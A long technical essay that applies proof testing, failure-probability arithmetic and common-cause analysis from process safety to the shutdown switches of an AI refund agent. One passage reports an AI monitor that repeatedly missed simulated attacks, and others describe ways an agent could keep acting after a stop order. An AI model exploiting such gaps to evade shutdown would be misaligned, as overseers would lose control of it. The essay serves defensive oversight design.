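When a network fault ends, the agent may reconnect and report that it is healthy, but that report shouldn't clear the trip. Under the Machinery Regulation, a machine mustn't start unexpectedly when its power or communication link returns. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar rule for status displays. A server marks an agent as unreachable after missed heartbeats, and an operator's quarantine overrides whatever the agent reports about itself. The protocol only shows an agent's status, so the gate still has to keep the agent out.

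After someone releases a machine's emergency stop, the machine stays off until someone restarts it with a separate control. iTeh Standards adds that the stop must be reset where it was triggered, which makes it harder for someone in another room to clear it without seeing what happened. In software, the shop could allow resets only on a screen that shows why the gate tripped and which refunds it is holding, and keep the button that starts the agent somewhere else.

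The shop should name the person who may clear the trip, and a deputy for nights and holidays. Before clearing it, that person should confirm that:

1. Someone has found the cause, and the corrected agent handles the complaints it got wrong correctly.
2. The payment company's records match the shop's accounts, or a clerk is responsible for each difference.
3. The refunds still in the queue have gone back for a new decision, because the agent approved them under the wrong reading of the policy.
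4. The agent has new permissions, and the payment server refuses the old ones.
5. The counter and the gate both work, with a test refund that the gate refuses.

The gate should record who cleared the trip, when, and what they checked. It should also save the trip to disk, so restarting the gate can't clear it by accident.

The agent can then start at one refund a second, the same slow pace as after an alert, with both limits still active. The delay for customers is small, since even 400 waiting refunds would take less than seven minutes at that speed.

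## How can an operator know that the shutdown path works?

If the gate refuses a test refund before the restart, that shows only that it worked that day. The agent may then run for a year before anyone has to stop it again. In that time the shop's developers will add and rename tools and replace servers, and any of these changes could break the shutdown path without affecting ordinary refunds.

### Faults that wait for an emergency

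On the night of December 10, 2005, a tank at the Buncefield oil depot in England was filling with petrol. *Buncefield*, the official report by the Competent Authority Strategic Management Group, says the tank had a gauge that staff used to monitor the level and an independent switch that should have stopped the filling automatically. The gauge stuck, as it had on and off since August, so people knew about that fault. Nobody knew that the switch was faulty too. It needed a padlock to hold it in its working position, and according to the website Human Factors 101, nobody had fitted one because the supplier hadn't explained its importance to the installer, the maintenance contractor or the site operator. The tank overflowed, and the vapor exploded.

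A software fault can go unnoticed for just as long. Cloudflare (2025), a company that carries web traffic for other businesses, has a killswitch for disabling traffic rules that malfunction. Its engineers had used it several times and had a written procedure. On December 5, 2025, they followed that procedure to turn off some test rules, but they had never used the killswitch on a rule of that type. The killswitch skipped the rule correctly, but the code that ran next had contained a mistake for many years. It expected a result from the rule and crashed when there was none. Websites behind 28% of Cloudflare's traffic returned errors for about 25 minutes.

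Knight Capital's order counter was also a stop mechanism, and it had been broken for seven years when Knight needed it. The SEC found that Knight had no written rules about unused code on its live servers, such as a requirement to test the code after staff had accessed it.

### The average chance of failure

Process plants look for hidden faults by testing the shutdown path periodically, a practice called proof testing. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, explains that the longer a system goes without a test, the more likely it is to contain a dangerous fault that nobody has noticed. This probability keeps rising until someone finds and repairs the fault.

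Suppose hidden faults occur at random, at an average rate of λ a year. Green and Bell (2017), in *Proof Testing… A key performance indicator for designers and end users*, give the probability that a single channel (one shutdown path with no backup) has failed by time *t* after a successful test:

*P*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−λ*t*)

As long as λ*t* is below about 0.1, this is almost the same as λ*t*. The probability then climbs in a straight line from zero just after one test to λ*T* just before the next, where *T* is the time between tests. Its average is half the final value:

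PFDavg ≈ λ*T* / 2

PFDavg is the average probability that the shutdown function fails when someone needs it. The formula divides by two because a fault occurs, on average, midway between two tests and stays hidden for half the interval.

Suppose the refund shop's shutdown path develops one hidden fault every two years on average, so λ is 0.5 per year. With yearly tests, PFDavg is 0.5 × 1 / 2 = 0.25. This approximation is rough because λ*T is well above 0.1, and the exact average is 0.21. Monthly tests reduce PFDavg to 0.021 and weekly tests to 0.005. If the agent runs out of control once a year, the shop would fail to stop it about once every 4 or 5 years with yearly tests, every 48 years with monthly tests and every 200 years with weekly tests.

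Safety standards divide PFDavg into bands called safety integrity levels (SILs).

| Safety integrity level | PFDavg | Test schedule that puts the shop in this band |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 or more | Yearly |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | Monthly |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | Weekly |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | None of these |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | None of these |

The shop can use these bands as a scale, but weekly tests alone wouldn't justify calling its gate "SIL 2". *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime*, a paper from the industrial control systems maker Yokogawa, lists two further requirements: enough tolerance of hardware faults, and evidence that the system's designers and builders used methods that prevent design mistakes.

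HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example* restricts the formula to functions needed no more than once a year and assumes that repairs are short compared with the test interval. If the shop had to stop its agent every week, engineers would measure failures per hour instead.

HSE calculates a value for each part of the path, including people, and adds them up. Its separate guidance on control systems counts an operator as part of the safety system if the operator has to act. HSE typically assumes that even in a well-designed system the operator fails to take the right action one time in ten, or one time in a hundred at best. If the refund agent's shutdown always depended on the supervisor pressing a button, the total with monthly tests would be about 0.12, and testing the software every week would only lower it to about 0.105. An automatic trip avoids most of the 0.1 that the operator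 contributes.

### What a monthly test misses

Real tests sometimes miss faults, according to HSE, although we have assumed so far that every test reveals every fault. Staff can't test some components without destroying them, exposing workers to danger or stopping production, and sometimes the test method is too weak.

Suppose the shop's monthly test begins when the supervisor presses the stop button and ends when the gate refuses a refund. It never tests the counter that should trip the gate automatically, or the nightly job that turns database rows into payments. Yokogawa's formula splits the faults into those a test can reveal and those it can't:

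PFDavg ≈ *c*λ*T* / 2 + (1 − *c*)λ*L* / 2

Here *c* is the test's coverage, the share of hidden faults it reveals, and *L* is the time the other faults stay hidden. If the monthly test reveals 80% of faults and the rest stay hidden for up to three years, the result is 0.017 + 0.15, or about 0.17. That is eight times the value for a perfect monthly test, and almost all of it comes from the faults the test misses.

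| Test schedule | Faults it reveals | PFDavg |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 100% | 0.021 |
| Monthly | 80% | 0.17 |
| Weekly | 80% | 0.15 |
| Monthly | 95% | 0.06 |
| Monthly, plus a full test every three months | 80% monthly, the rest every three months | 0.03 |

Testing weekly instead of monthly adds a lot of work for very little gain here. Adding a full test four times a year helps far more.

HSE's example has the same pattern. A valve has 0.016 dangerous failures a year, and the plant can test it fully only at a shutdown every four years, so its average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg) is 0.032. The operator can also move the valve part of the way every three months, which reveals a stuck valve but not one that fails to close completely. This reduces the PFDavg to 0.015. Repeating the partial test every hour would only reduce it to 0.014.

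The refund path has a failure probability of 0.17, or about one in six, which puts it below level 1. Wood points out in *What is Good Practice for the Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems* that engineers have less guidance for such weak safeguards, although plants have many that still contribute to safety.

Coverage is also hard to know. *An Examination of the Effectiveness of Proof Testing Regimes for Emergency Shutdown Valves* (Kriescher, 2025) estimated the coverage of valve tests with two methods based on expert judgment. The estimates differed by up to 3% for full tests and up to 22% for partial ones. If expert estimates differ this much for valves, the shop shouldn't trust its own guess of 80%.

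An operator could measure a shutdown test's coverage, meaning the share of faults it detects, by planting faults in a copy of the system. A developer might rename the refund tool, stop one gate from receiving revocation messages, and make eight other changes without telling the tester. If the test reveals eight of the ten faults, its coverage is about 80% for the kinds of fault the developer thought to plant.

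### Do software faults have a rate?

These calculations assume that faults occur at a constant average rate, which is reasonable for a large number of valves. But software faults are systematic, so the 2.1% chance of failure doesn't apply to a gate, which either has a given fault or doesn't, however often the shop tests it.

Functional safety engineers largely accept this objection. HSE relies on reliable hardware, backups and regular tests to protect against random breakdowns, but it calls for controls against systematic faults throughout the system's life, from the first hazard analysis to the last modification. In its guidance on modifications, HSE asks for competent people, protection against unauthorized or ill-conceived changes, and a check afterward that the safety function still works.

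These controls address the sources of faults. In HSE's breakdown of incidents involving control systems, reproduced by the UK's Institute of Measurement and Control (InstMC, 2018), the primary cause was a specification mistake in 44% of cases and a later modification in 20%. In the shop, a specification mistake might be a list of refund routes that leaves out credit codes. A proof test based on that list would pass every month, so someone who didn't write the list should check it.

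The shop therefore needs to test the shutdown path after every change to the gate, the payment server, the sign-in settings, or the agent's framework, tools or model. Since its outages, Cloudflare has released most configuration changes gradually and reversed them automatically if monitoring shows trouble. The shop could release a new version of the gate in the same way, one copy of the payment server at a time. But it has to send a stop order to every copy at once, because the agent would keep issuing refunds through any copy that hadn't received it, so the shop has to test the code that handles the order before an emergency.

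The arithmetic is still useful if λ describes faults caused by changes rather than wear. Suppose the shop makes 50 relevant changes a year and one in a hundred breaks the shutdown path, which again gives one hidden fault every two years. The fraction of time the path is broken is the number of faults a year multiplied by the average time, in years, that each stays hidden. With monthly tests, each fault stays hidden for half a month on average, so the fraction is again 0.021, however irregularly the faults arrive.

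Testing after each change shortens that time from weeks to minutes for the faults the test can reveal. But the shop won't hear about every change. The payment company may update its software, or the sign-in provider may change a default setting. If half the faults come from changes like these, they still go undetected until the monthly test, and PFDavg falls only to about 0.01.

The formula also treats emergencies and hidden faults as unrelated, but one software update could cause both. For example, developers might give the agent a new payment tool that it misuses and that bypasses the gate. The chance that the shutdown fails that day would be far higher than the 2.1% average.

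The shop also can't learn its real fault rate quickly. Green and Bell calculate a rate from 14 dangerous failures among 750 identical devices over ten years, and they recommend a statistical correction when there are fewer than ten failures. The shop has only one gate. Even if a hidden fault occurs every two years on average, the shop has about a 60% chance of a year without any, so twelve successful monthly tests are weak evidence that faults are rarer than that. The shop can use the figures to choose between testing more often and testing more thoroughly, but not to promise that the shutdown will work 98 times in 100.

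### A proof test for the refund agent

HSE asks for tests under the conditions expected at a real trip, and for tests that run from the sensor to the final element. It also asks for a written procedure with pass criteria set in advance. For the refund agent, this could look as follows.

| Step | The test passes if |
|---|---|
| Let the counter trip the gate | The alert comes at 20 wrong refunds and the gate shuts at 200, with no help from staff |
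| Press the stop button at full load | The payment company accepts no refund more than 3 seconds after the order |
| Leave the queue full and run the nightly job | Neither produces a payment |
| Try the old tokens | Every copy of the payment server refuses all 8, and the issuer refuses to renew them |
| Cut off the policy service | The gate refuses refunds, and the stop button still works |
| Restore normal operation | A valid refund goes through, the gate refuses an invalid one, and every setting is back to normal |

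The shop needs to trip the shutdown once automatically and once manually because the two trips test different things. For the automatic trip, the tester gives the agent made-up complaints about goods with no recorded return. If the payment server slows the agent to one refund a second after the alert, this trip takes about three minutes and never puts the system under heavy load. For the manual trip, the complaints come with valid returns, so they don't set off the counter's alert and all 8 subagents can run at their full 40 calls a second.

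The shutdown test should run under full load, because an idle agent would pass almost any test. Under load, stop orders can get stuck behind other traffic, as they did in the trials by Zhan and colleagues. The subagents should be working in parallel, some in the middle of a call and others waiting for approval, with refunds in the queue. Khan's probes can check the framework's own pause and cancel functions separately, without any payments.

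After each trip, the tester should check the payment company's records before the dashboard. HSE gives the example of a chemical reactor, where staff should measure the flow of cooling water rather than check that the pump is running. They should also measure the resistance on the stirrer rather than its speed, because a shaft that has lost its blades still turns. A "stopped" label on a process is like the pump signal. It may be correct, but it doesn't show whether money is still moving, which the shop needs to know.

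To measure the stopping time, the tester finds the last refund that the payment company accepted after the stop order. At the shop's usual delays, the company should accept about 88 refunds after the order, the last of them 2.2 seconds after it. The shop's and the payment company's clocks may differ by a second, a large error in such a short measurement. Sending one marked refund just before the test and comparing its two timestamps would reveal the difference.

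The tester also has to watch for longer than 3 seconds, because a subagent could use an access token for up to 15 minutes. The nightly job may not run until midnight, so it's easier to start it by hand while the gate is shut. The test should also include a cancellation request to the courier's agent, but an answer of "canceled" isn't enough for a pass.

### Old tokens and lost connections

To test whether the tokens have been revoked, the tester saves copies of the 8 access tokens and their refresh tokens before the trip. The tester has to try them after the gate has reopened with new permissions, but before the old tokens would have expired anyway. Trying them only while the gate is shut wouldn't show whether they had been revoked, because the gate then refuses every refund, even one requested with a valid token.

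One refused call per token doesn't show that every server will refuse that token. Some servers may still accept a credential after others have started refusing it, as happened with the Google keys that Leon deleted. The tester should send several calls to each copy of the payment server.

Green and Bell's list for a test procedure includes checks that equipment moves to its safe position when it loses its signal or supply. For the gate, the tester first confirms that a valid refund goes through, so that a later refusal can be attributed to the disconnection, then disconnects the policy service. The gate should refuse the next refund. The tester should repeat the test with a policy service that answers too slowly, since an overloaded service is more likely than one that is down. The tester should also repeat it after restarting the counter, to check that the count hasn't gone back to zero.

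The sign-in service needs the same treatment because the supervisor may need it to reach the stop button. Cloudflare protected its internal tools with its own products, so a failure of its whole network could have locked out the engineers who had to fix it. It has since built backup ways to sign in to 18 key services. After exercises in small teams, more than 200 employees practiced using these backups in a drill on April 7, 2026.

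Cloudflare's killswitch failure is also a reason to vary the test. If the supervisor always stops the same tool at the same level, the shop learns nothing about the other tools and levels. Over a year, the tests should cover each of the agent's tools and each of the four shutdown levels, though the highest level may have to wait for a planned outage.

### Putting everything back

Testing a safeguard can disable it. The Buncefield switch had a test lever, and *CAST Analysis Of The Buncefield Incident* (Elliott, 2016) lists the maker's instruction to replace the padlock after each test so that the lever couldn't fall or stay in the wrong position. HSE wants test procedures to specify how staff return sensors to service and verify that they have done so.

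For the refund test, someone may have raised the limit of 200 to get a longer run, exempted the test customers from the count, or connected the payment server to a stand-in that records refunds instead of paying them. The tester should write down each change when making it. After the test, a second person should compare the live settings with those from before the test, because the person who forgot to undo a change will probably also forget to look for it. The agent should stay off until this check is complete.

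### Partial tests, full tests and live systems

The whole procedure takes a few hours, so the shop can't run it every day, but a small part can run automatically. Once an hour, a program could send the live gate a $1 refund with a retired permission and alert the supervisor if the gate lets it through. This would quickly reveal a broken permission check, but not a broken counter or a forgotten route to the payment company.

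| Test | How often | Where | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One refund with a retired permission | Every hour, automatically | Live system | The counter, the queue, other routes |
| Both trips, old tokens and lost connections | After every change | Copy of the system | Differences between the copy and the live system |
| Stop button at full load | Every month | Live system, at a quiet hour | The counter, the nightly job |
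| The whole procedure | Every three months | Live system, at a quiet hour | Routes that nobody has listed |

Monthly tests fit HSE's rule of thumb, which sets the test interval at about a tenth of the time between faults or between emergencies. In the shop, faults are two years apart and emergencies are one year apart.

A copy of the system is the right place to plant faults or try a new version of the gate, because a failure there doesn't affect the live system. But a copy often has fewer servers, different credentials and newer software. Cloudflare's killswitch caused the crash only in an older version of the company's traffic software. The same command caused no error in the newer version, so a test on a copy running that version would have passed.

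Live tests have to be safe for customers. HSE accepts that a plant sometimes can't test under real trip conditions, but the operator must then explain how the test would still reveal the faults that matter. For the full-speed run, the shop could use its live machines and connect only the last link to the stand-in. It could then repeat the stop at low speed with $1 refunds to its own cards to test the real link.

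Shops will be tempted to skip tests before a holiday, when developers are busy and nobody wants an interruption. Yokogawa counts a test as missed if it is late by more than 10% of the test interval, or about three days for a monthly test. If a shop tested monthly for half the year and every three months for the rest, PFDavg would be 0.042 even if each test caught every fault, compared with 0.021 for monthly testing all year. The less frequent testing would also fall in the season when the agent issues the most refunds.

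### What to record

Green and Bell recommend recording the equipment's condition both when the tester found it and when the tester left it. The first record is useful only if nobody restarts or repairs the gate just before the test. A gate that works only after a restart would have failed in a real emergency, and the tester should record that failure even if the fix took a minute.

For each test, the shop should record:

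- who ran it, who checked the settings afterward, and when
- the versions of the model, the agent framework, the gate and the payment server
- the number of calls a second, refunds in the queue and subagents at work when the stop order went out
- the stopping time, and the number and value of the refunds that the payment company accepted after the order
- which old tokens the tester tried, where, and with what result
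- every fault, whether it would have prevented a real shutdown, how staff repaired it, and the result of the repeat test

Someone with the authority to keep the agent switched off should review these records. Green and Bell advise reviewers to look for slower responses even when a test passes. If the refund agent's stopping time rises from 2.2 seconds to 2.5 and then to 2.8, each test is within the 3-second limit, but the next busy season may push the time past that limit.

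## Do several shut-offs make shutdown more reliable?

With monthly tests, the refund shop's shutdown path has about a 2.1% chance of being broken when somebody needs it. Adding a second shut-off that can also stop the refunds could make shutdown more reliable. If the two failed independently, they would rarely both be broken on the same day, but they may share a weakness. A second shut-off also causes more needless stops.

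### Either, both or two out of three

Engineers use the term "voting" for the rule that combines several shut-offs. Lundteigen gives the example of two shutdown valves in the same pipe, one after the other. The flow stops if either valve closes, so this is one-out-of-two voting. In the shop, every refund might have to get past a token check and then a separate block, so a wrong refund would go out only if both failed.

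However, either shut-off can also stop the refunds by mistake. If the shop requires both to trip, it gets fewer needless stops, but a hidden fault in either one is enough to prevent a necessary stop. Two-out-of-three voting is a compromise. It uses three shut-offs and stops the refunds when any two trip, so it takes two mistaken trips to cause a needless stop and two hidden faults to prevent a necessary one.

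The table assumes that each shut-off develops one hidden fault every two years, trips needlessly four times a year and takes a day to reset after each trip. It also assumes that the shop tests every shut-off monthly and that all faults and trips are independent.

| Voting | PFDavg | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|
| One shut-off | 0.021 | 4 a year |
| One out of two | 0.0006 | 8 a year |
| Two out of two | 0.04 | 1 in 11 years |
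| Two out of three | 0.0017 | 1 in 4 years |

One-out-of-two voting, where either gate is enough for a stop, suits the shop's gates because a needless stop does less harm than a missed one. Sensors, logic and final elements can each have their own voting rule, so the shop could also use three counters and require two of them to agree. The counters should not all compare refunds with the same list of returns, because a late list would trip all three.

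Extra copies of a server don't count as extra shut-offs. If the shop runs three copies of its payment server, the agent can send refunds through any of them, so all three have to block refunds to stop it. This is three-out-of-three voting, which is worse for safety than a single server. A standby copy that takes over after a crash doesn't help much either. Lundteigen counts such a pair of controllers as a single channel, because only one of them gives commands at a time. The three copies of Khan's gate keep it running after a crash, but a mistake in its rules would be in all three.

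### Faults that hit both shut-offs

A common-cause failure is one event that disables several supposedly separate safeguards. Engineers often describe the risk with a single number, β, the share of a channel's faults that hit the other channel too. If each channel develops λ hidden faults a year and the shop tests both every *T* years, one-out-of-two voting gives:

PFDavg ≈ ((1 − β)λ*T*)² / 3 + βλ*T* / 2

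The first term covers separate faults that happen to overlap. The chance that both channels have failed grows with the square of the time since the last test, so its average between tests is a third of its value just before the next test. The second term is the one-channel formula, applied only to the shared faults.

| β | PFDavg | Part due to shared faults |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0006 | None |
| 10% | 0.0025 | 82% |
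| 20% | 0.0045 | 92% |
| 50% | 0.011 | 99% |
| 100% | 0.021 | All |

If only one fault in ten disables both shut-offs, the chance of failure is about four times what it would be with independent faults, and most of it comes from these shared faults. A third shut-off with the same weakness would lower PFDavg only from 0.0025 to 0.0021. Halving β, the proportion of faults that are shared, would lower it to about 0.0016, so the shop gains more by separating two shut-offs properly than by adding a third.

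Needless trips can have shared causes too. If one needless trip in ten comes from an event, such as a holiday rush, that sets off every channel, two-out-of-two voting produces a needless stop about every two years instead of every 11.

### What plants have measured

The oil and gas industry long took its β values mainly from expert judgment and nuclear plants. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) checked them against experience at six Norwegian oil and gas installations. Researchers from SINTEF, a Norwegian research organization, went through about 12,000 maintenance notifications with staff who knew the equipment. They looked for cases where similar components had failed from the same root cause and staff had discovered the failures at the same time, usually in the same test.

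| Equipment | Dangerous undetected failures | Of these, in shared events | Earlier β | Suggested β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 5% | 12% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 5% | 20% |
| Pressure safety valves | 148 | 32 | 5% | 11% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 7% | 15% |
| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 6% | 15% |

The suggested values are at least double most of the earlier ones, so many plants have probably overestimated how much their backups protect them.

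The exact percentages are less certain. The 68 shutdown valves failed in only 12 events, and the valves in an event didn't always belong to the same safety function. The percentages also depend heavily on the counting method. Of 54 failed level transmitters, 13 had failed in three shared events of nine, two and two transmitters. Three accepted formulas give a β of 24%, 13% or 18% for these failures. The researchers relied mainly on the third formula and then adjusted the results by judgment.

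β varied even more between plants, from 5% to 40% for shutdown valves. About 45% of the shared causes came from design, 35% from operation, maintenance and modifications, and 20% from the environment. In one case, 11 valves failed to close because somebody had installed a type that opens on failure instead of one that closes.

SINTEF's *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021) bases its new β values on the 2015 study but lowers the value for shutdown valves from 12% to 8%. More data may follow, since operators are testing a way to share their failure records with SINTEF automatically (Lundteigen and Håbrekke, 2026, *APOS 2.0*).

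### Why software needs its own values

The shop can't apply the 8% or 12% figure for valves to its gates. Hauge and colleagues left out the logic units, the part of a plant's safety system most like a software gate, because they had too few failures to analyze and the installations didn't label the parts consistently.

Copies of a program also share every mistake, whereas identical valves corrode at different speeds. Tyrväinen (2021), in *Probabilistic modelling of common cause failures in digital I&C systems*, reviewed how nuclear engineers handle this and found general agreement on a β of 100% for identical programs doing the same job. With that β, adding a second copy of the same gate in the shop would leave PFDavg at 0.021.

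A software fault causes a failure only when something triggers it. Two gates with the same fault may not fail together if they receive different inputs. But when both check the same refund, both receive the input that could trigger the fault. If both gates used the same faulty code for reading large numbers, like the code Shaw found in one of Oathpost's interceptors, a 17-digit order number would get past both.

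Different programs should do better, though nobody knows by how much. Tyrväinen cites guidance from EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry, that recommends a β of 0.1% to 10% for separate systems with similar functions and platforms that act under different plant conditions. For channels within one system, EPRI recommends a value near 100% even if their equipment and software differ, because a mistake most likely comes from the specification they share. If the shop's two gates use the same list of refund routes and it omits credit codes, neither gate will block a credit code, even if different people wrote their programs.

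These values of β rest largely on judgment because there are few failures to count, so the shop should try several values and see whether its choice of design changes.

### What two switches may have in common

Hauge and colleagues distinguish a root cause, which starts the failure, from a coupling factor, which lets it spread. If a certificate expires and both switches use it, the expiry is the root cause and the shared certificate is the coupling factor. The shop can list what its switches have in common even though it can't foresee every root cause.

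| Shared by both switches | What could go wrong | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Identity provider | The operator can't sign in to either switch during an outage | Give one switch a local sign-in |
| Cloud region | The region fails while agents elsewhere keep working | Run one switch in another region |
| Administrator account | Somebody locks, deletes or steals it | Use different people and accounts |
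| Deployment pipeline (the system that installs new software) | One bad release breaks both | Release changes to each separately, days apart |
| Policy file | One wrong line exempts the refund tool from both | Have different people write the two sets of rules |

A shared part is dangerous when the stop order needs it but the agent doesn't. For example, subagents with self-contained tokens can keep working during a sign-in outage that locks out the operator. Other shared failures are safe but disruptive. If a gate that fails closed loses its identity provider, the refunds stop needlessly.

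Plants can also overlook such connections. During a fire at one installation in the SINTEF study, several emergency valves closed too slowly. One hydraulic unit powered them all, and air had probably remained in its lines after a recent overhaul. Hauge and colleagues recommend treating a shared unit like this as a separate component with its own failure rate, instead of counting its failures in β.

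Complete separation can be impractical, and plants sometimes accept less. Offshore, the process shutdown and emergency shutdown systems may close the same valve. For a spring-closed valve, Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Application of IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 in the Norwegian Petroleum Industry* (2020) allows the two systems to share only the valve body and the actuator that moves the valve. Each system has its own solenoid valve, a small electrical valve that makes the actuator move. According to Lundteigen, the emergency system must still be able to close the main valve if the other system's solenoid valve fails. This arrangement protects the plant against a fault in either system's sensors, logic or solenoid valve, but neither system can close the main valve if it seizes open.

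The shop would get similar protection from two separate stop services that could each set the same "blocked" flag in the payment server. A lost message or a failed sign-in would disable only one service, but a release that made the server ignore the flag would defeat both. Even if the flag developed a hidden fault only once every 20 years, it would add 0.0021 to PFDavg with monthly tests, as much as the shared faults add when β is 10%. The shop should therefore keep the shared part simple and test it after every release.

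### Two designs for the refund agent

Suppose the shop is choosing between two designs, each with two switches. In the first, the operator uses one identity service both to revoke the agent's tokens and to disable its record. In the second, the operator revokes the tokens, and the payments team runs a separate block between the payment server and the payment company. The block has its own sign-in, software releases and stop button.

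| What goes wrong | Both switches in the identity service | Token revocation and a separate block |
|---|---|---|
| The identity service is down | Neither switch works | The block stops the refunds |
| The payment server accepts revoked tokens | Refunds continue until the tokens expire | The block stops the refunds |
| The queue is full of approved refunds | They go out | The block stops them |
| A bad release disables the block | Doesn't apply | Revocation stops new refunds, but the queue goes out |
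| The agent e-mails credit codes | Revocation stops them if the e-mail system checks tokens | The same |
| Nobody notices the wrong refunds | They continue | They continue |

The second design is better because its switches act at different points and rely on different information, since the block works without checking whether a token is valid. In the first design, both switches depend on the same service, the same administrators and the same token check in the payment server.

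Nobody has measured β for either design. If half of all faults hit both switches in the first design and a tenth do in the second, PFDavg is about 0.011 for the first and 0.0025 for the second. The first design is still better than a single switch, but it provides much less protection than an operator who sees two switches on the screen might expect.

The difference almost disappears if both designs wait for the supervisor, because the supervisor's 0.1 chance of failure brings the totals to about 0.11 and 0.10. The automatic counter can also be a shared weakness, so it needs the same attention as the gates. One stop button that signals both switches can save time in an emergency, but each switch should also have its own button in case the shared one fails.

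### Testing and building them differently

A second shut-off can hide a fault in the first. If the supervisor presses the stop button and the next refund fails, either shut-off may have blocked it. The tester therefore has to check each shut-off with the other disabled, preferably using a stand-in for the payment company.

The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association has a similar rule for counting a real shutdown as a proof test. The shutdown must provide the same information as the test and fall in the second half of the test interval. Plant staff must separately test any equipment the shutdown didn't exercise and make sure that every redundant channel gets a test.

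It also helps to test the two switches at different times. The 61508 Association's *Staggered Proof Testing Coefficients* (2024) shows how to calculate the benefit. If the shop tests each switch monthly, with the two tests two weeks apart, independent faults are less likely to overlap. Their contribution to the chance that both switches are broken at once falls by more than a third.

Shared faults matter more, and for them the gain depends on what staff do after a failed test. If staff check the other switch for the same fault that day, a shared fault stays hidden for about one week on average instead of two. With a β of 10%, this lowers PFDavg from 0.0025 to about 0.0013 without adding scheduled tests. If they repair only the switch they were testing, they lose most of this benefit.

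Plant staff don't always look for a shared cause when several devices fail. In the SINTEF study, six fire dampers on the same air inlet failed a test, and the same six failed again two years later without further investigation. Hauge and colleagues also found that staff often hadn't recognized that failures were shared, even when the same kind of fault had appeared in many tests.

If two shut-offs share a mistake and both tests miss it, staff won't find it, which is a reason to use different technologies. Norwegian rules require two independent levels of protection for process equipment. Lundteigen says these are usually an electronic shutdown system and a mechanical safety valve that opens by itself when the pressure gets too high. A software error can't disable the valve.

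The shop could get something similar by paying the agent's refunds from a separate account that a clerk tops up each morning. When the money ran out, the refunds would stop even if the counter, the tokens and the stop button had all failed. The shop would have to make sure the account couldn't go into debt or refill automatically.

Hauge and colleagues warn that using different technologies may also lead to more mistakes, because technicians become less familiar with each type of equipment. They see less benefit for valves than for level measurement, where one method may work badly when the liquid changes. For the shop, a second technology means another procedure to learn, so it should choose one that covers a known weakness of the first.

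### Why multiplying can mislead

A vendor might offer three safety layers that each stop 95% of incidents and calculate that together they stop 99.99%. The calculation multiplies three failure rates of 5%, which is valid only if a failure in one layer doesn't make the others more likely to fail.

Layers can fail together even without a common part, because some incidents are hard for all of them. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby made this argument, which Tyrväinen describes, about a complex and a simple system protecting the same plant. Suppose nine in ten of the shop's emergencies are easy, and each of two layers fails in 1% of them. In the other tenth, the agent uses a new, unlisted tool, and each layer fails half the time. Overall, each layer fails in 5.9% of emergencies. Multiplying 5.9% by itself gives a joint failure rate of 0.35%, but the true rate is 2.5%, about seven times as high.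 Nearly all of the joint failures come from the hard cases.

Anthropic's monitoring test shows the same effect in AI systems. The monitor missed 20 of the 40 simulated attacks in all ten runs. If every attack had been equally hard to catch and the runs had been independent, at most about three would have been missed all ten times. Rerunning the same monitor mostly gave it another chance at attacks it could already catch.

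Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2009) warn in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* that uncritical calculations can produce extremely good but unrealistic figures. They use the results to compare designs and track a system's performance over time, not as true values. The shop can use its figures the same way, as long as it counts two switches as independent only where it has evidence that they are.

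Some of that evidence is easy to collect. The tester can shut down the identity service, lock the administrator account or cut off the cloud region, one at a time, and check that at least one switch still stops the refunds. A developer can put the same wrong line in a test copy of the policy file and see whether both gates let the refund through. These tests cover only the connections somebody has thought of, so the shop should still allow for some shared faults in its calculation after both switches pass.
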